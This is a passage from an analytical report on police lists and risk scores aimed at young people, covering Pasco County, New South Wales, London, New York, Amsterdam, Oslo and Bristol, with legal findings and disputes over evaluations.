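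Former deputies had told the Tampa Bay Times that they were ordered to make targets' lives miserable. The emails support their account. One deputy wrote that "the goal is to get them to move away or go to prison". Another, who handled the citations, listed helping to get people evicted from thirteen addresses as his main achievement of the year, and his supervisor praised him for it in a performance review. The plaintiffs' lawyers presumably picked the most damaging items from hundreds of hours of video, so these examples don't show how a typical visit went. But the supervisor's praise makes it hard to dismiss the evictions as one deputy going too far.

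Nocco's office credited the programme with a fall in property crime, accused the Tampa Bay Times of bias against the police and said it would not back down. The newspaper compared Pasco with the seven largest police jurisdictions nearby and found that property crime had fallen by a similar amount there, while violent crime had risen only in Pasco. This comparison is rough, since the areas may differ in other ways, but it is better than looking at Pasco alone. The county's crime figures are also a flawed measure, because if deputies succeeded in making people move away, any crimes those people went on to commit would appear in another county's figures.

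### The Pasco settlement

Public officials did little to restrain the programme. Florida's attorney general's office said it did not oversee elected sheriffs, and the state's law enforcement department said it had no authority over local agencies. Nocco had twice won election without an opponent. Residents challenged the programme in federal court. The sheriff fought the case for more than three years and settled in December 2024, just before trial. According to Wilson, the sheriff admitted three violations of the US Constitution.

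- The Fourth Amendment limits searches and intrusions by the police. Like any visitor, a deputy has an implied licence to walk up to a front door and knock. The checks on the plaintiffs' homes went beyond that licence.
- The First Amendment protects close personal relationships, including those within a family. The checks directly interfered with them, in effect punishing relatives for living with somebody on the list.
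- The Fourteenth Amendment guarantees due process, meaning fair procedures before the state takes away a person's liberty. The checks interfered with the plaintiffs' liberty.

The sheriff also agreed to pay a six-figure sum and never to bring the programme back, a promise the federal court can enforce. But all three admissions are about what deputies did at the plaintiffs' homes. They do not establish that the algorithm was inaccurate or that keeping such a list is unconstitutional, and none of them concerns the list of schoolchildren. Another police force could read them as permission to rank children by their risk of future offending, as long as its officers behave better when they visit people's homes.

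### How police in New South Wales chose children

The New South Wales police ran the Suspect Targeting Management Plan from 2000 to 2023. Local commands chose people they suspected of repeat offending, then watched, stopped, searched and visited them more often to deter them from further crime. The scheme gave officers no new legal powers. About 27% of the people police listed under its second version between 2005 and 2018 were under 18.

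Under that version, any officer could nominate someone. Local police then rated the person's risk as low, moderate, high or extreme, and a meeting decided whom to target. As Yeong (2020) explains in *An evaluation of the Suspect Target Management Plan*, the meeting could choose people from any category. Police listed some young people they had rated low or medium risk, and some who had never been charged, according to the Justice and Equity Centre's *Legal organisations remain concerned about the impact of secret policy on children*.

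Those findings came from the state's police watchdog, the Law Enforcement Conduct Commission. The commission's *An investigation into the formulation and use of the NSW Police Force* (2020) recommended fifteen changes, including that police adopt a risk assessment tool validated for children. The police accepted all fifteen and introduced a third version of the scheme that November. The commission's *An investigation into the use of the NSW Police Force Suspect Targeting Management Plan* (2023) examines how that version worked for the 133 young people on it in its first six months.

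The new version had a score, the Crime Severity Index, which the police said was not a risk assessment. Each offence is worth 185 minus its rank in an official list ordered by seriousness, so murder, which ranks first, is worth 184. Software combines a person's recent charges, which carry the most weight, with other police records such as incident reports, and shows local officers everyone who scores more than 400.

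The software can count one arrest several times. If police arrest a boy for assault and bring two charges, it counts the incident report and both charges. The police admitted this and said the cut-off of 400 allowed for it. But a single cut-off cannot correct the error, because some arrests lead to one charge and others to five.

The score also leaves out court outcomes, so a charge that a magistrate dismisses counts as much as a conviction. The police replied that courts are slow, and that children's courts often dismiss charges or record no conviction to divert a child, which doesn't mean the child was innocent. The point about diversion is fair, but it doesn't justify counting charges that the prosecution later withdrew. The commission's first investigation had also found that courts dismissed many of the charges it checked.

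In practice, officers did not have to use the score. In a police survey in March 2023, no intelligence officer relied on the score alone, and between a quarter and a third used only local knowledge. The Law Enforcement Conduct Commission found scores for 128 of the 133 young people. The median was 953, so most had a substantial recent record. But 38 scored below 400, including five who scored zero. For 11 of the 38, the written reasons for choosing them did not match the charges on file. In one boy's entry, police wrote only that they believed he was committing crime, without naming the type.

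Selection was so loose that there was no fixed rule to test, but Yeong's figures allow a rough estimate of the list's precision under the second version. In the year after listing, about half the under-18s committed a serious violent or property offence that a court found proven. The police were therefore mostly choosing young people who were in real trouble, as they claimed. But the other half had no such offence proven against them, and the estimate doesn't show whether extra policing was the right response to either half.

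### The disputed Aboriginal share

The commission's first investigation covered all 429 young people whom police put on the scheme between August 2016 and August 2018. The commission reported that 72% were possibly Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander. The police said the correct figure was 47%.

Both figures came from police records. The commission counted everyone whose file had a "possible ATSI" alert, which gave 307 people. The police argued that this count was too high, because some people identify as Aboriginal in one encounter and not in others, whether by mistake or on purpose. The police used a statistical rule to settle the inconsistent cases, as the official statistics agencies do, and got 200. The alert was a loose measure, since an officer could complete it without asking the young person. The police figure is probably better for comparison with other statistics.

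Aboriginal people are about 4.5% of the state's 12- to 25-year-olds, so even on the police's lower count, their share of the list was ten times their share of the population. Kim and Cheng's data imply that 20 to 30% of children who had contact with the justice system were Aboriginal, so the Aboriginal share of the list was roughly twice the Aboriginal share of that group. Heavier offending records could explain some of that difference, but those records depend partly on where police patrol.

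In the second investigation, 64 of the 133 young people (48%) were Aboriginal. The two counts used different records, so the difference from 72% does not show an improvement. The scheme's guidelines called for "equitable representation", but the commission found no practical strategy for achieving it.

The Law Enforcement Conduct Commission blamed the selection process for repeating and compounding the existing imbalance, and worried about officers' bias. Reducing officers' discretion might not solve the problem, because a formula applied to everybody can produce a list as skewed as one officers put together by hand if the records it uses are skewed. Queensland's Serious Repeat Offender Index gives every young person with an offence in the past year a daily score, and labels anybody who scores 6 or more a serious repeat offender. In September 2021, 69% of the 341 young people with that label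 were Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander, according to figures the commission cites.

### Searches and home visits

Between November 2020 and February 2022, police searched 84 of the 133 young people at least once. They carried out 457 searches and found nothing in 415 of them, or 91%. Fifteen young people accounted for 60% of the searches.

Police in New South Wales generally need reasonable grounds to suspect that a person is carrying something like drugs or stolen goods before searching them without a warrant or an arrest, and being on a list does not meet that test. Yet under one boy's action plan, the document setting out how police would deal with him, officers were to patrol around his home to "exploit person search opportunities". The plan also noted that he was not on bail. Under another plan, transport police were to stop and speak to the young person whenever they saw him.

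The commission read 62 search records and judged that 24 of the searches probably did not comply with the law. In ten cases, officers seemed to have relied heavily on the young person's place on the list when deciding to stop him. The police objected that the commission had not checked officers' notebooks or video. The commission answered that the police could have supplied this material and did not. The 62 records were not a random sample, so the proportion may not hold for all 457 searches. But the police's own audit, which covered 210 young people on the scheme, found that 61% of the relevant records lacked enough information to show that officers had used their powers lawfully.

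One boy's file shows how searches could add to a record. Police searched him 33 times in about seven months and found one unlawful item, a fishing knife. They made 26 of the searches at railway or bus stations, most often after stopping him for something like spitting, swearing or travelling without a ticket, and they usually fined him too. Other teenagers who dodge fares mostly do it unobserved. Some records were also duplicated, and the Law Enforcement Conduct Commission warned that this may have raised young people's severity scores. The Los Angeles points system had a similar flaw, but it added points for police contacts by design.

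Home visits were even more common. Police visited 104 of the 133 young people, though only 14 action plans mentioned visits. They visited one young person 103 times in six months. A 17-year-old in state care had 65 visits in about four months, 44 of them after 9 pm. On one day, officers came at 00:40, 10:00, 21:26 and 22:05. His action plan also included a fitness programme, contact with his school and sessions with a youth officer, but his file recorded no referral to the programme and no contact with a youth or school officer. Some of the 65 visits may have been bail checks, which police had better grounds to make, but the records often don't make the reason for a visit clear.

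His case was fairly typical. Two-thirds of the action plans included at least one measure designed for young people, but almost half of the young people experienced only what police called disruption, such as searches, visits and bail checks.

### One family's record

In February 2021 police added a 15-year-old boy on bail to the list. When they came to explain the scheme in March, he and his mother refused to sign the notification letter, and she threatened to complain about harassment. Police continued their bail checks, often late in the evening, and added visits under the scheme. One officer came at 03:55 and another at 23:10 the next evening.

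In June a youth liaison officer talked to the boy about a fitness programme at a police youth club, and he agreed to go, although he had told other officers that he wasn't interested. While the youth officers were getting on well with him and his mother, other police kept coming to the house. After one visit at 02:30, officers told the mother that the visits would stop when the scheme ended. Other officers came the next afternoon, and she asked why they were still visiting when her son was no longer on bail. A week later, another officer came to check his bail.

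By July the boy was going to the youth club regularly, seeing a youth justice worker and avoiding the friends he had offended with. Police noted that he had not been involved in serious crime for a long time and decided to suspend his case, but they then visited six more times that month.

The file is good evidence of how police treated the family, but it cannot show why he stopped offending. A supporter of the scheme could fairly count him as a success, because he was on the list and his offending stopped. His mother might credit the youth liaison officer. He might also have stopped anyway, as many 15-year-olds do.

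### What the watchdog concluded

The Law Enforcement Conduct Commission's first report found that the scheme appeared to have led to "unreasonable, unjust, and oppressive" dealings with young people. Its second report found that little had changed. The commission considered that using the scheme on children amounted to "agency maladministration". Under the law that governs the commission, this term covers an established police practice that is, or may be, unreasonable, unjust, oppressive or improperly discriminatory in its effect. The words "or may be" make this a fairly low bar. The commission also found signs that some searches and visits were unlawful, but did not try to determine whether each one was unlawful.

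Its analysis of home visits is the strongest part of the legal case, because it does not depend on what an officer suspected at the time. No statute or court decision allowed police to enter private land for a check under the scheme (STMP). As in Florida, officers had only the implied licence that lets anybody walk up to a front door. They needed a legitimate purpose, could not interfere with the occupiers' privacy or dignity, and had to leave if told to. Many officers did not know this. One told a family on camera, "we can do as many STMP checks as we want".

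Police also failed to adapt to what they learned about the children. In February 2021, one boy's mother told officers that a brain injury had made him very forgetful. An officer didn't record his impairment in detail and recommend alternatives to arresting him until ten months later. Two months after that, police arrested him four times, including three times for breaking a bail condition that banned him from being drunk in public.

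The commission made no formal finding because the police gave up the practice first. By June 2023 they had cut the number of young people on the scheme to 40 and planned another version for July. In October they told the commission that they had stopped using it on young people and would end it for adults in December. They said they were developing a replacement aimed at serious crime and repeat offenders, which would deliver "better outcomes for young people". They promised to consult the commission on it. The commission's report does not describe how officers would choose people under the replacement.

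### Did the scheme reduce crime?

The best evidence for the scheme comes from Yeong's evaluation for BOCSAR, the state's crime statistics bureau. It covers 10,106 people whom police listed between 2005 and 2018, about 2,700 of them under 18. Yeong compared each person's proven offences in the year before listing with those in the year after. The evaluation used only crimes that victims usually report, such as robbery, burglary and theft, so that closer policing would not distort the count.

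Among under-18s, 65% had at least one of these offences in the year before listing. The share fell by 14 percentage points in the year after. Over the same period, the share who received a custodial sentence rose from 13% to about 20%.

Yeong states that these figures do not prove the scheme caused the fall, but argues that they probably understate its benefit. People's offending had been rising before police listed them, and Yeong sees no reason to expect it to fall without the scheme.

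Offending is likely to fall after listing even if the police do nothing. Suppose that 1,000 boys each have a one-in-five chance of committing a burglary in any three months, and that police list the 200 or so who commit one in the spring. In the next three months, only about 40 of those boys will commit another. The number of listed boys committing burglary has fallen by 80%, although each boy is as likely to commit one as before. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it affects any scheme that selects people just after they have done unusually badly.

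Macdonald (2020) showed the effect in *Demonstrating an illusory reduction in crime via sampling*, using 100,000 simulated people whose tendency to offend never changed. Each crime raised a person's chance of being listed. Offending appeared to climb before listing and drop sharply afterwards, much as in Yeong's graph, and the average fell by 9%. Yeong's method can therefore find a fall even when the scheme has no effect. The size of the illusion depends on the assumptions, so the simulation cannot establish that the whole fall Yeong found was illusory. Another critic, Watson, concluded that the evaluation's weaknesses prevented any reasonable assessment of the scheme.

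BOCSAR accepted much of this in its *Response to comments on 'An evaluation of the Suspect Target Management Plan'* (2021). The bureau agreed that the estimates may have overstated the fall, then repeated the analysis without the three months on either side of the listing date, when the spike was highest.

| Change in share offending (percentage points) | Original estimate | Without the months around listing |
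|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −6.1 | −2.4 |
| Under-18s | −14.2 | −6.1 |
| Aboriginal people | −4.3 | −1.5 (not statistically significant) |

The fall for under-18s was 4 points in a stricter version that left out six months on either side and followed people for two years. BOCSAR concluded that the scheme was still associated with less crime, except perhaps among Aboriginal people, for whom the evidence was much weaker.

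That conclusion is weaker than it looks. The bureau also ran these checks on a third critic's data, which were simulated so that the scheme had no effect, and the checks still showed a fall. The bureau rightly objected that the simulation was unrealistic, partly because it ignored police discretion. But passing a check that can find a benefit where none exists is poor evidence of a real one. The remaining fall of 4 to 6 points might be real or might be left over from the spike.

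Yeong's argument that the scheme worked by deterrence has a similar flaw. The evaluation grouped people by how long they spent in custody in the year after listing. Under-18s who spent no time in custody accounted for nearly half of the fall in young people's offences, which Yeong took as a sign that the extra attention had deterred them. But people who stop offending for any reason are more likely to stay out of custody, so this group will contain many who had stopped, whether or not the scheme deterred them.

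Critics of the scheme should be equally careful about blaming it for the rise in custody. If offending peaked just before listing, courts would have dealt with many of those offences in the months that followed, so some of the extra sentences would have been imposed without the scheme. The watchdog's files show how the scheme could have added to them, since every bail check is a chance to catch a breach, but they don't show how often breaches caught this way led to a sentence.

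### Weighing the two kinds of evidence

The watchdog's reports and the evaluation are compatible. A scheme could prevent some burglaries and still involve unlawful searches, and waking a family at three in the morning might even deter crime. The two also cover different periods, because the evaluation stops at people listed in 2018, before the version of the scheme that the second report examines.

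The police complained that the Law Enforcement Conduct Commission had not consulted victims of crime or examined what would happen to offending if the scheme ended. Both points are correct, and the second is important because files from children on the list can't show what the same children would have done without it. The files were well suited to the commission's purpose, which was to judge how police treated young people. They show whom police listed, what officers did and often whether the law allowed it. If anything, they understate the contact, since officers don't record everything.

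Local police commands were supposed to review each young person every three months and decide whether the scheme was working, but incomplete case files made that hard to judge. Of the 457 searches, 340 were recorded only in the main police database, so an officer relying on the case files would have missed about three-quarters of them.

A fair test would compare listed children with similar children whom police did not list. If police had listed everyone above the cut-off score of 400 and nobody below it, researchers could have compared children just either side of it, since a boy who scores 390 is probably much like one who scores 410. But officers listed some children who scored zero and were free to leave out others with high scores. Yeong suggested offering social services alongside the extra policing in some police areas, chosen at random. That would show whether the services help, but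 it would not measure the effect of the policing itself.

Ending the scheme does not test its effect on crime either, because only 40 young people were left on it by June 2023. Even a large change in their behaviour would be too small to see in the crime figures of a state of about eight million people.

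## Gang databases and youth lists in London, New York and Amsterdam

Police in Pasco County and New South Wales chose people mainly for what they thought those people had done. Gang databases also take into account whom a young person spends time with, which is hard to prove and even harder to disprove.

### The London Gangs Matrix

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) set up the Gangs Violence Matrix after the 2011 riots to rank gang members by the violence they might commit or suffer. According to the Met, officers could add someone only if reliable intelligence from more than one source identified that person as a gang member. The Met defined a gang as a fairly durable, mostly street-based group of young people who see themselves as a group, whom others see as one, and who take part in crime and violence.

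Officers gave each person points for violence and weapons offences, and for intelligence about access to weapons or involvement in gang violence. A suspected homicide carried one of the highest weights. The total determined whether the person was graded red, amber or green. The grade could also reflect the person's risk of becoming a victim, so a boy who had been stabbed could be on the same list as his attacker.

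MOPAC, the London mayor's policing office, tracked who was on the list. The table uses the October counts from its *Review of the Metropolitan Police Service Gangs Violence Matrix* (2022).

| Year | People | Under 18 | Black | Graded green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 3,331 | about 626 (19%) | 78% | 54% |
| 2017 | 3,783 | about 522 (14%) | 78% | 64% |
| 2019 | 2,746 | about 253 (9%) | 81% | 65% |
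| 2021 | 2,012 | 154 (8%) | 80% | 65% |

Almost everyone on the list was male. Most people were in green, the lowest band, but in 2021 only about 31% of under-18s were, compared with about 80% of people aged 25 or over. Most likely, police added people when they were young and active, then left them on the list as they became less active. The average stay was more than two years, and at any time 38% of those listed had a harm score of zero, according to the Mayor of London's *Mayor publishes Gangs Matrix review* (2018).

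London's overall population, which is about 13% Black, is a poor comparison for the Gangs Matrix, a list of people suspected of violence. Amnesty International compared the list with young people responsible for serious youth violence, of whom 27% were Black, as reported in Police Professional's *MPS Gangs Matrix is 'counterproductive and racially discriminatory'*. By that measure, Black people were on the Matrix at about three times the expected rate. MOPAC found hardly any excess when it used police records of threats to life, where Black males were about 74% of the suspects and victims, though it warned that these cases were few and came disproportionately from certain boroughs.

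Neither comparison settles the matter, because the Matrix was for gang violence and the police decide which violence counts as gang violence. In 2021 the police attributed to gangs 81% of shootings in which someone was hit, but 15% of knife injuries among under-25s. If officers are quicker to call a group of Black boys a gang, the bias will affect both the list and the figures used to check it.

MOPAC also modelled what predicted inclusion. Offending history, age and sex were the strongest predictors, and ethnicity had a smaller but statistically significant effect. The model could understate ethnicity's effect because police records of offending may already be biased. It could also overstate that effect if it left out genuine evidence of gang membership.

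### How the names spread

Local police units shared their lists with councils, youth offending teams, probation, health and education services. The Met wanted these partners to offer mentoring, rehousing and help with school or work. But *Integrated Through Risk*, based on interviews with a British team of police and other agencies working on gangs, found that risk scoring was in tension with a public-health approach and that the team's compromises consistently favoured risk scoring.

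The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, investigated after Amnesty raised concerns. In November 2018 it announced that the database had a valid purpose but that the Met's use of it had led to multiple serious breaches of the law. The ICO's statement, which the privacy blogger Dissent (2018) reposted, gives several reasons:

- Police shared the data in bulk, without separating high-risk people from low-risk ones, and there were no agreements governing what the recipients could do with it.
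- The list did not clearly distinguish victims from offenders.
- Some boroughs kept informal lists of people they had removed, and police went on monitoring them.
- For years nobody at the centre had effectively overseen or audited the data, and the Met had not assessed the effect on equality.

The informal lists are the most troubling of these for a young person trying to leave a gang, because the surveillance might continue even after an official decision that he had left.

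In January 2017, an employee of Newham Council, in east London, emailed an unredacted list of alleged gang members to 44 recipients, according to the ICO. The list contained the names and addresses of 203 people and reached rival gangs. Some of the people listed later became victims of violence, but investigators could not say whether the leak was the cause, according to BBC News' *Newham Council fined £145,000 over gangs list leak*.

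The lawyers who later challenged the Matrix said this sharing put people at risk of school exclusion, eviction, loss of benefits and having children taken into care, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Met to overhaul ‘racist’ Gangs Matrix after landmark legal challenge*. Elizabeth Denham, then the Information Commissioner, raised some of the same concerns in the ICO's *Metropolitan Police gangs matrix*, saying people needed to know that inclusion would not damage their chances of a home or a job. It is unclear how many people lost a home or a school place this way.

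### The settlement and the new list

The Met removed 374 people after the regulator's notice, according to BBC News' *Met Police remove 374 names from gangs matrix*. The rights group Liberty also brought a court case against the Met for the musician Awate Suleiman and the campaign group UNJUST UK. The Met settled in November 2022, days before the hearing, and admitted that it had operated the Matrix unlawfully and breached the right to private and family life, according to Liberty's *Met to overhaul ‘racist’ Gangs Matrix after landmark legal challenge* (2022). By then it had removed more than 1,100 people, nearly two-thirds of the list, according to Computer Weekly's *Met police removes nearly two thirds of people from Gangs Matrix*. That is close to the number rated green a year earlier.

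The Metropolitan Police closed the Matrix on 13 February 2024 and turned to the Violence Harm Assessment, which does not use gang membership as its test. The force combines crime reports on knife crime, gun crime, aggravated burglary and homicide, and can add intelligence, which it scores by reliability. Each crime report's score falls by a third after every 12 months. If each cut applies to what remains, a report worth 100 points in the first year is worth about 67 in the second and 44 in the third.

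The latest counts come from the Metropolitan Police's *Violence Harm Assessment figures* (2026).

| | Matrix, October 2021 | Violence Harm Assessment, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2,012 | 1,632 |
| Under 18 | 154 (8%) | 452 (28%) |
| Black | 80% | 62% as seen by officers, 45% self-defined |

The new list is smaller but has almost three times as many children. Its scoring probably explains much of this. Points fade over time, so older people whose violence is in the past drop off, and a 15-year-old with a recent knife offence no longer needs a gang connection to qualify. People also leave the new list faster. In the four months to July 2026, 770 people joined and 710 left.

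The two figures for ethnicity differ partly because 15% of people did not state theirs and 11% described themselves as Mixed. The self-defined figure is better for comparison with the census, but the higher figure may be more relevant to how police treat people, because officers go by appearance when deciding whom to stop. Katrina Ffrench, UNJUST UK's founder, and the lawyer Louise Whitfield accept that the new tool is more systematic, has time limits and is not shared with other agencies. They still call it racially discriminatory, because 67% of those on it in 2024 were Black and the Met could not explain why. The share alone doesn't prove discrimination, but the Met ought to be able to explain it, having already had to abandon one such list.

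### Did the Matrix reduce violence?

The Met claimed that the Matrix saved lives, citing a study of about 7,000 people who had been on the list. Their convictions and cautions rose before police added them to the list, fell sharply while they were on it and kept falling, but more slowly, after they came off. How often they were victims of crime followed a similar pattern. The mayor's 2018 review also concluded that the Matrix reduced offending.

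As in New South Wales, some of the fall would probably have happened anyway. Many of those listed were also in custody (37% in October 2021), where they couldn't commit street robberies in London. The Matrix may have helped to put dangerous people there, as the Met could argue, but a before-and-after graph can't show whether it did.

London's homicides did not rise after the Matrix closed. *Violence crackdown drives London’s homicide rate to record low* (Jacques, 2026) reports 152 homicides in 2019, 133 in 2021 and 97 in 2025, when the rate per head was the lowest on record. The Met credits its targeting of dangerous offenders, an extra 1,000 arrests a month and technology such as facial recognition. The fall is evidence against any claim that London needed this particular list, but not against targeting in general, because the new list had replaced the Matrix.

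### The New York gang database

The New York City Police Department (NYPD) keeps a Criminal Group Database of alleged members of gangs and smaller "crews". In April 2025 it listed 13,200 people as active members, 99% of them Black or Hispanic, according to Courthouse News' *Civil rights groups blast NYPD gang database as racist, arbitrary* (2025). Roughly half of the city's residents are Black or Hispanic. Most of those listed were young men and boys, and police have added children as young as 11.

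Civil rights groups sued in federal court that month. LatinoJustice's *Class Action Complaint* (2025) alleges that police label people gang members arbitrarily and then spread the label throughout the department. The alleged grounds for adding someone to the database include tattoos, emojis and attendance at public events, according to Hoodline (2026), and gang colours or living in public housing, according to Smart Cities Dive. If these allegations are right, the criteria fit many teenagers who have never joined a gang, because a boy who grows up on an estate with an active crew can hardly avoid its colours, parties or members.

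The NYPD says that gangs and crews cause a substantial share of the city's gun violence. It uses the database to track rivalries, so that when a crew member is shot, detectives know who might retaliate. This is a sensible reason to keep records on people who carry guns, but a weaker one for listing a child because of an emoji. Detectives find the database useful, but that doesn't show that it has reduced shootings.

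New York City's Department of Investigation, which includes the police inspector general, reported on the NYPD's gang database in April 2023 and issued an update in October 2025. Between the two reports, the NYPD changed its rules on who can nominate a person for the database and how it reviews nominations and removals, according to the revision history in its *Criminal Group Database* (2026).

In December 2025 the judge in the lawsuit, Brian Cogan, initially declined to let the three plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone listed. He also ordered them to drop their pseudonyms, because the city could not otherwise test whether they were suitable representatives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Black New Yorkers’ ‘Gang’ Database Lawsuit Hits Pseudonym Snag* (2025). But the city failed to get the case dismissed, according to The Legal Aid Society's *Plaintiffs Defeat City’s Motion to Dismiss* (2026).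 That ruling lets the claims proceed without deciding whether the database is constitutional. The plaintiffs have since given their names in a *First Amended Class Action Complaint*. The NYPD updated its policy in February 2026 and was still defending the database in April.

### Amsterdam's Top600 and Top400

Amsterdam's lists openly combine help with pressure. The city started the Top600 in 2011 for people with repeated arrests for crimes such as robbery, burglary and serious assault. It later added the Top400 for younger people it feared would go on to commit similar crimes. A case manager coordinates the police, prosecutors, schools and care services around each person. Anyone who reoffends faces quick prosecution, but the same team may also arrange schooling, debt advice or psychiatric care.

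The city argues that a dozen agencies used to deal with the same young man without knowing what the others were doing. This is a good argument for coordination, but coordination also makes it hard for a boy to accept help from a psychiatrist while refusing contact with the police.

The Top600 also aims to stop younger brothers and sisters from following the same path, so a child can attract official attention because of what an older brother did. Such children may well need help, but they have committed no offence. ProKid raises a similar problem because its original version gave children under 12 a colour based on police reports about them and their home, including reports in which the child was a victim or a witness. A girl who saw her father hit her mother could therefore be rated a higher risk. The only use of ProKid Plus was to find candidates for the Top400.

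In Nirit Peled's documentary *Mothers* (2022), women with sons on the Top400 describe attention that felt more like surveillance than support. A handful of mothers can't represent hundreds of families, but city statistics would not capture the experiences they describe. Amsterdam has reported that people offended less after they were placed on the Top600, but everyone on that list qualified through repeated arrests, so their offending might have fallen anyway.

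### What officers in Oslo saw in the records

In a chapter of *Critical Perspectives on Predictive Policing* (Galis, Gundhus and Vradis, 2025), the Norwegian researchers Pernille Erichsen Skjevrak and Helene Gundhus look more closely at the step before any visit, when somebody reads police records and decides which children are "at risk". They studied KIBU, an Oslo police project that ran from 2019 to 2021, by interviewing 18 people, mostly police, and observing the project's last round.

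KIBU was supposed to find children before they became repeat offenders. Analysts searched three police databases for under-18s in one part of the city who had been involved in a "negative incident" in the past year. They put these children on a green list, active young offenders on a yellow list and adult role models on a red one.

Nobody had defined "negative incident". Police sometimes record passers-by as potential witnesses, so analysts had to judge whether a child had been there by chance. One analyst said it could depend on whether the child was 10 or 100 metres away, or knew the person who committed the crime. Most of the children classed as green did, however, have criminal records.

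The analysts then gave each green child one point for each of eight warning signs:

- parents living apart
- drug use in the household
- mental health problems at home
- relatives with a criminal record
- friends or associates linked to crime
- the child's own use of alcohol
- the child's use of other drugs
- violence or abuse at home

A child could therefore score five points without having done anything. A good teacher, a football team or a reliable grandmother couldn't lower the score, because police databases don't record such things. The data on risk factors was also incomplete. Officers knew that a boy drank only if they had found him drunk, and the project eventually dropped alcohol for lack of data. After criticism at the police college, it also gave less weight to divorce.

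In 2019 the analysts put 66 children on the green list, 16 of whom scored four or more. The crime prevention officers visited or held formal talks with 50 young people, 49 of them from the list, so at least 33 had scored below four. The score hardly affected who got a visit, and some analysts objected to using it as grounds for sending uniformed officers to a child's home.

The police called the project a success, partly because 91% of the children had never had an assessment or preventive help. But prevention officers had long kept information in private folders, on sticky notes or in their heads. They may have already known some of these children and decided to leave them alone.

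Sixteen of the 50 children were later linked to another undesirable incident, and officers followed up five of those. Nobody tracked similar children who got no visit, so these numbers can't show whether the visits helped. The police mostly measured how many visits they made and how quickly.

*Discretion and net-widening*, by Gundhus and Skjevrak, also reports a more hopeful finding. As analysts and prevention officers discussed cases together, they began to worry that the records gave a one-dimensional picture and ignored young people's resilience. They changed their language to avoid stigmatising children, and no longer thought the data solid enough to justify police action by itself. These discussions may have been the project's most useful result. But the doubts about the data are hard to reconcile with 50 visits from a list of 66, unless practice changed after 2019.

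### Getting on, getting off and finding out

| List | Main way on | Main way off | Are people told? |
|---|---|---|---|
| London Matrix | Intelligence of gang membership | Police review | Not routinely |
| Violence Harm Assessment | Score for recent violence | No longer meeting the criteria | Usually not |
| New York database | Police judgement of gang membership | Police review | Not routinely |
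| Amsterdam Top400 | Police record and other concerns | City closes the case | Yes |
| Oslo green list | Recorded incident and analyst's judgement | Monitoring planned for 12 months | When officers make contact |

The fading scores in London's new list are an improvement, because a young person can get off the list by staying out of trouble, without having to persuade anyone that he has left a gang. But the Met has become less open about who is listed. Suleiman asked in 2019 whether he was on the Matrix, and the Met didn't tell him that he wasn't until December 2021, after he had threatened to sue, according to The Canary. Under the settlement, the Met agreed to tell people who asked whether they were listed and who had received their data. For the Violence Harm Assessment, it considers each request individually but expects to refuse most of them, as it would for someone under investigation.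 A person can complain to the regulator about a refusal.

Secrecy makes sense for a man whom police expect to shoot someone next week, but much less for many of the 452 children. The Met says inclusion can be a chance to divert vulnerable people from crime, but it can't do much of that without talking to them and their parents.

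## Risk models in shared children's databases

The gang lists in London and New York drew mainly on police records. In Bristol, the police and the city council added risk scores to a database meant for social workers. They set up a joint data team, Insight Bristol, in 2015, and its Think Family Database now holds records on about 475,000 current and former residents. Gary Davies, the former police chief superintendent who ran the team, wanted to find families whose problems were just beginning. A school might notice that a child was absent more often while the police knew about a first incident of domestic abuse, and neither fact alone would bring in a social worker.

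Most of what the public knows about the scores comes from Wilding and Burgess's *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted*, a June 2026 investigation for the non-profit newsroom Liberty Investigates and WIRED. The council stopped using two models of child exploitation in 2023, and nobody can now establish how well they worked.

### How the models scored a child

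The database joins about 35 sets of records from the council, the police, schools, the health service and the welfare system. A developer's slides, Cooke (2020), *Predicting Harm & Contextual Safeguarding*, list 30 indicators, including a criminal offence, school attendance below 90%, teenage pregnancy, free school meals, rent arrears and being a victim of domestic violence. The team measured how often and how recently each had occurred, first for the child and then for the family. A mother's rent arrears or an older brother's arrest therefore became part of a child's data.

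The council did not ask families for consent. It relied on laws that let agencies share data to carry out duties such as protecting children, and only later offered an opt-out in its tax letters. Davies argued that asking for consent would mislead people, because the agencies have to keep these records anyway. Each agency does have to keep its own files, but that doesn't mean the agencies had to combine them or score the children in them.

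The sexual exploitation model dates from 2016. Insight Bristol (2019) explained in an application for a policing award how it worked:

1. The team scored warning signs in police data, such as going missing, by how recent, frequent and serious they were.
2. A computer compared each child's data with the records of children whom the charity Barnardo's had accepted for support over sexual exploitation. It used those records as they stood when the support began, since the support itself would lower the visible risk.
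3. The team linked any two people who appeared together in at least three events, such as the same crime or missing-person report. Risk among a child's associates could then raise the child's own score.

The child's final score was the higher of the warning-sign score and the computer's prediction.

Accounts conflict about which data the criminal exploitation model, introduced in 2019, used. Bristol City Council's *How your data is used in modelling* describes the model as a simple sum of risk factors in police data. It made no predictions because there was no clearly defined group of criminally exploited children to train a predictive model on. But Cooke's diagram of the model also includes the council's data, and the 2026 investigation says the inputs included rent arrears and free school meals.

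### Victim and offender in one system

In the sexual exploitation model, a police flag counted towards a victim score if the person was under 18 and towards an offender score otherwise. Age does not reliably separate victims from offenders. Insight Bristol cited a 2012 report in which 155 of 2,409 victims of sexual exploitation were also identified as perpetrators, and noted that abusers often push victims to recruit others.

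The team had too few known offenders to train a model on, so it looked for adults with a lot of risk among their associates. It knew that these adults could also be witnesses, other victims or friends who knew nothing about the abuse, and that the model could not distinguish them from offenders. The team therefore called the results "Subjects Over 18" instead of offenders. The police were less careful with their own scoring system. They used it to send partner agencies a weekly "offender" list with a reason for each name, according to IICSA's *Child sexual exploitation by organised networks investigation report*, part of a national inquiry into child sexual abuse.

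The criminal exploitation model labelled every child's score a victim score, although it included police intelligence about drugs, burglary and weapons. A boy suspected of selling drugs would therefore move up a list of possible victims. This could help him, because dealers do exploit children and he may be given a youth worker instead of being arrested. But Cooke's slides show that intelligence staff also used the results to help decide what police officers should do, so officers might not treat him as a victim. A third model, for serious violence, gave each person both a victim score and an offender score.

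It makes sense to keep both kinds of information together, because a boy who has just been stabbed may be in danger and may also be planning revenge, and someone who sees only half his record could miss one or the other. But harm done to a child can then count against him. A mother who reports her son missing raises his score, and if she knows the police will see it, she may stop calling them. Jake Hurfurt of the campaign group Big Brother Watch warned of a similar effect in a 2021 opinion article for The Bristol Cable, a local news outlet.

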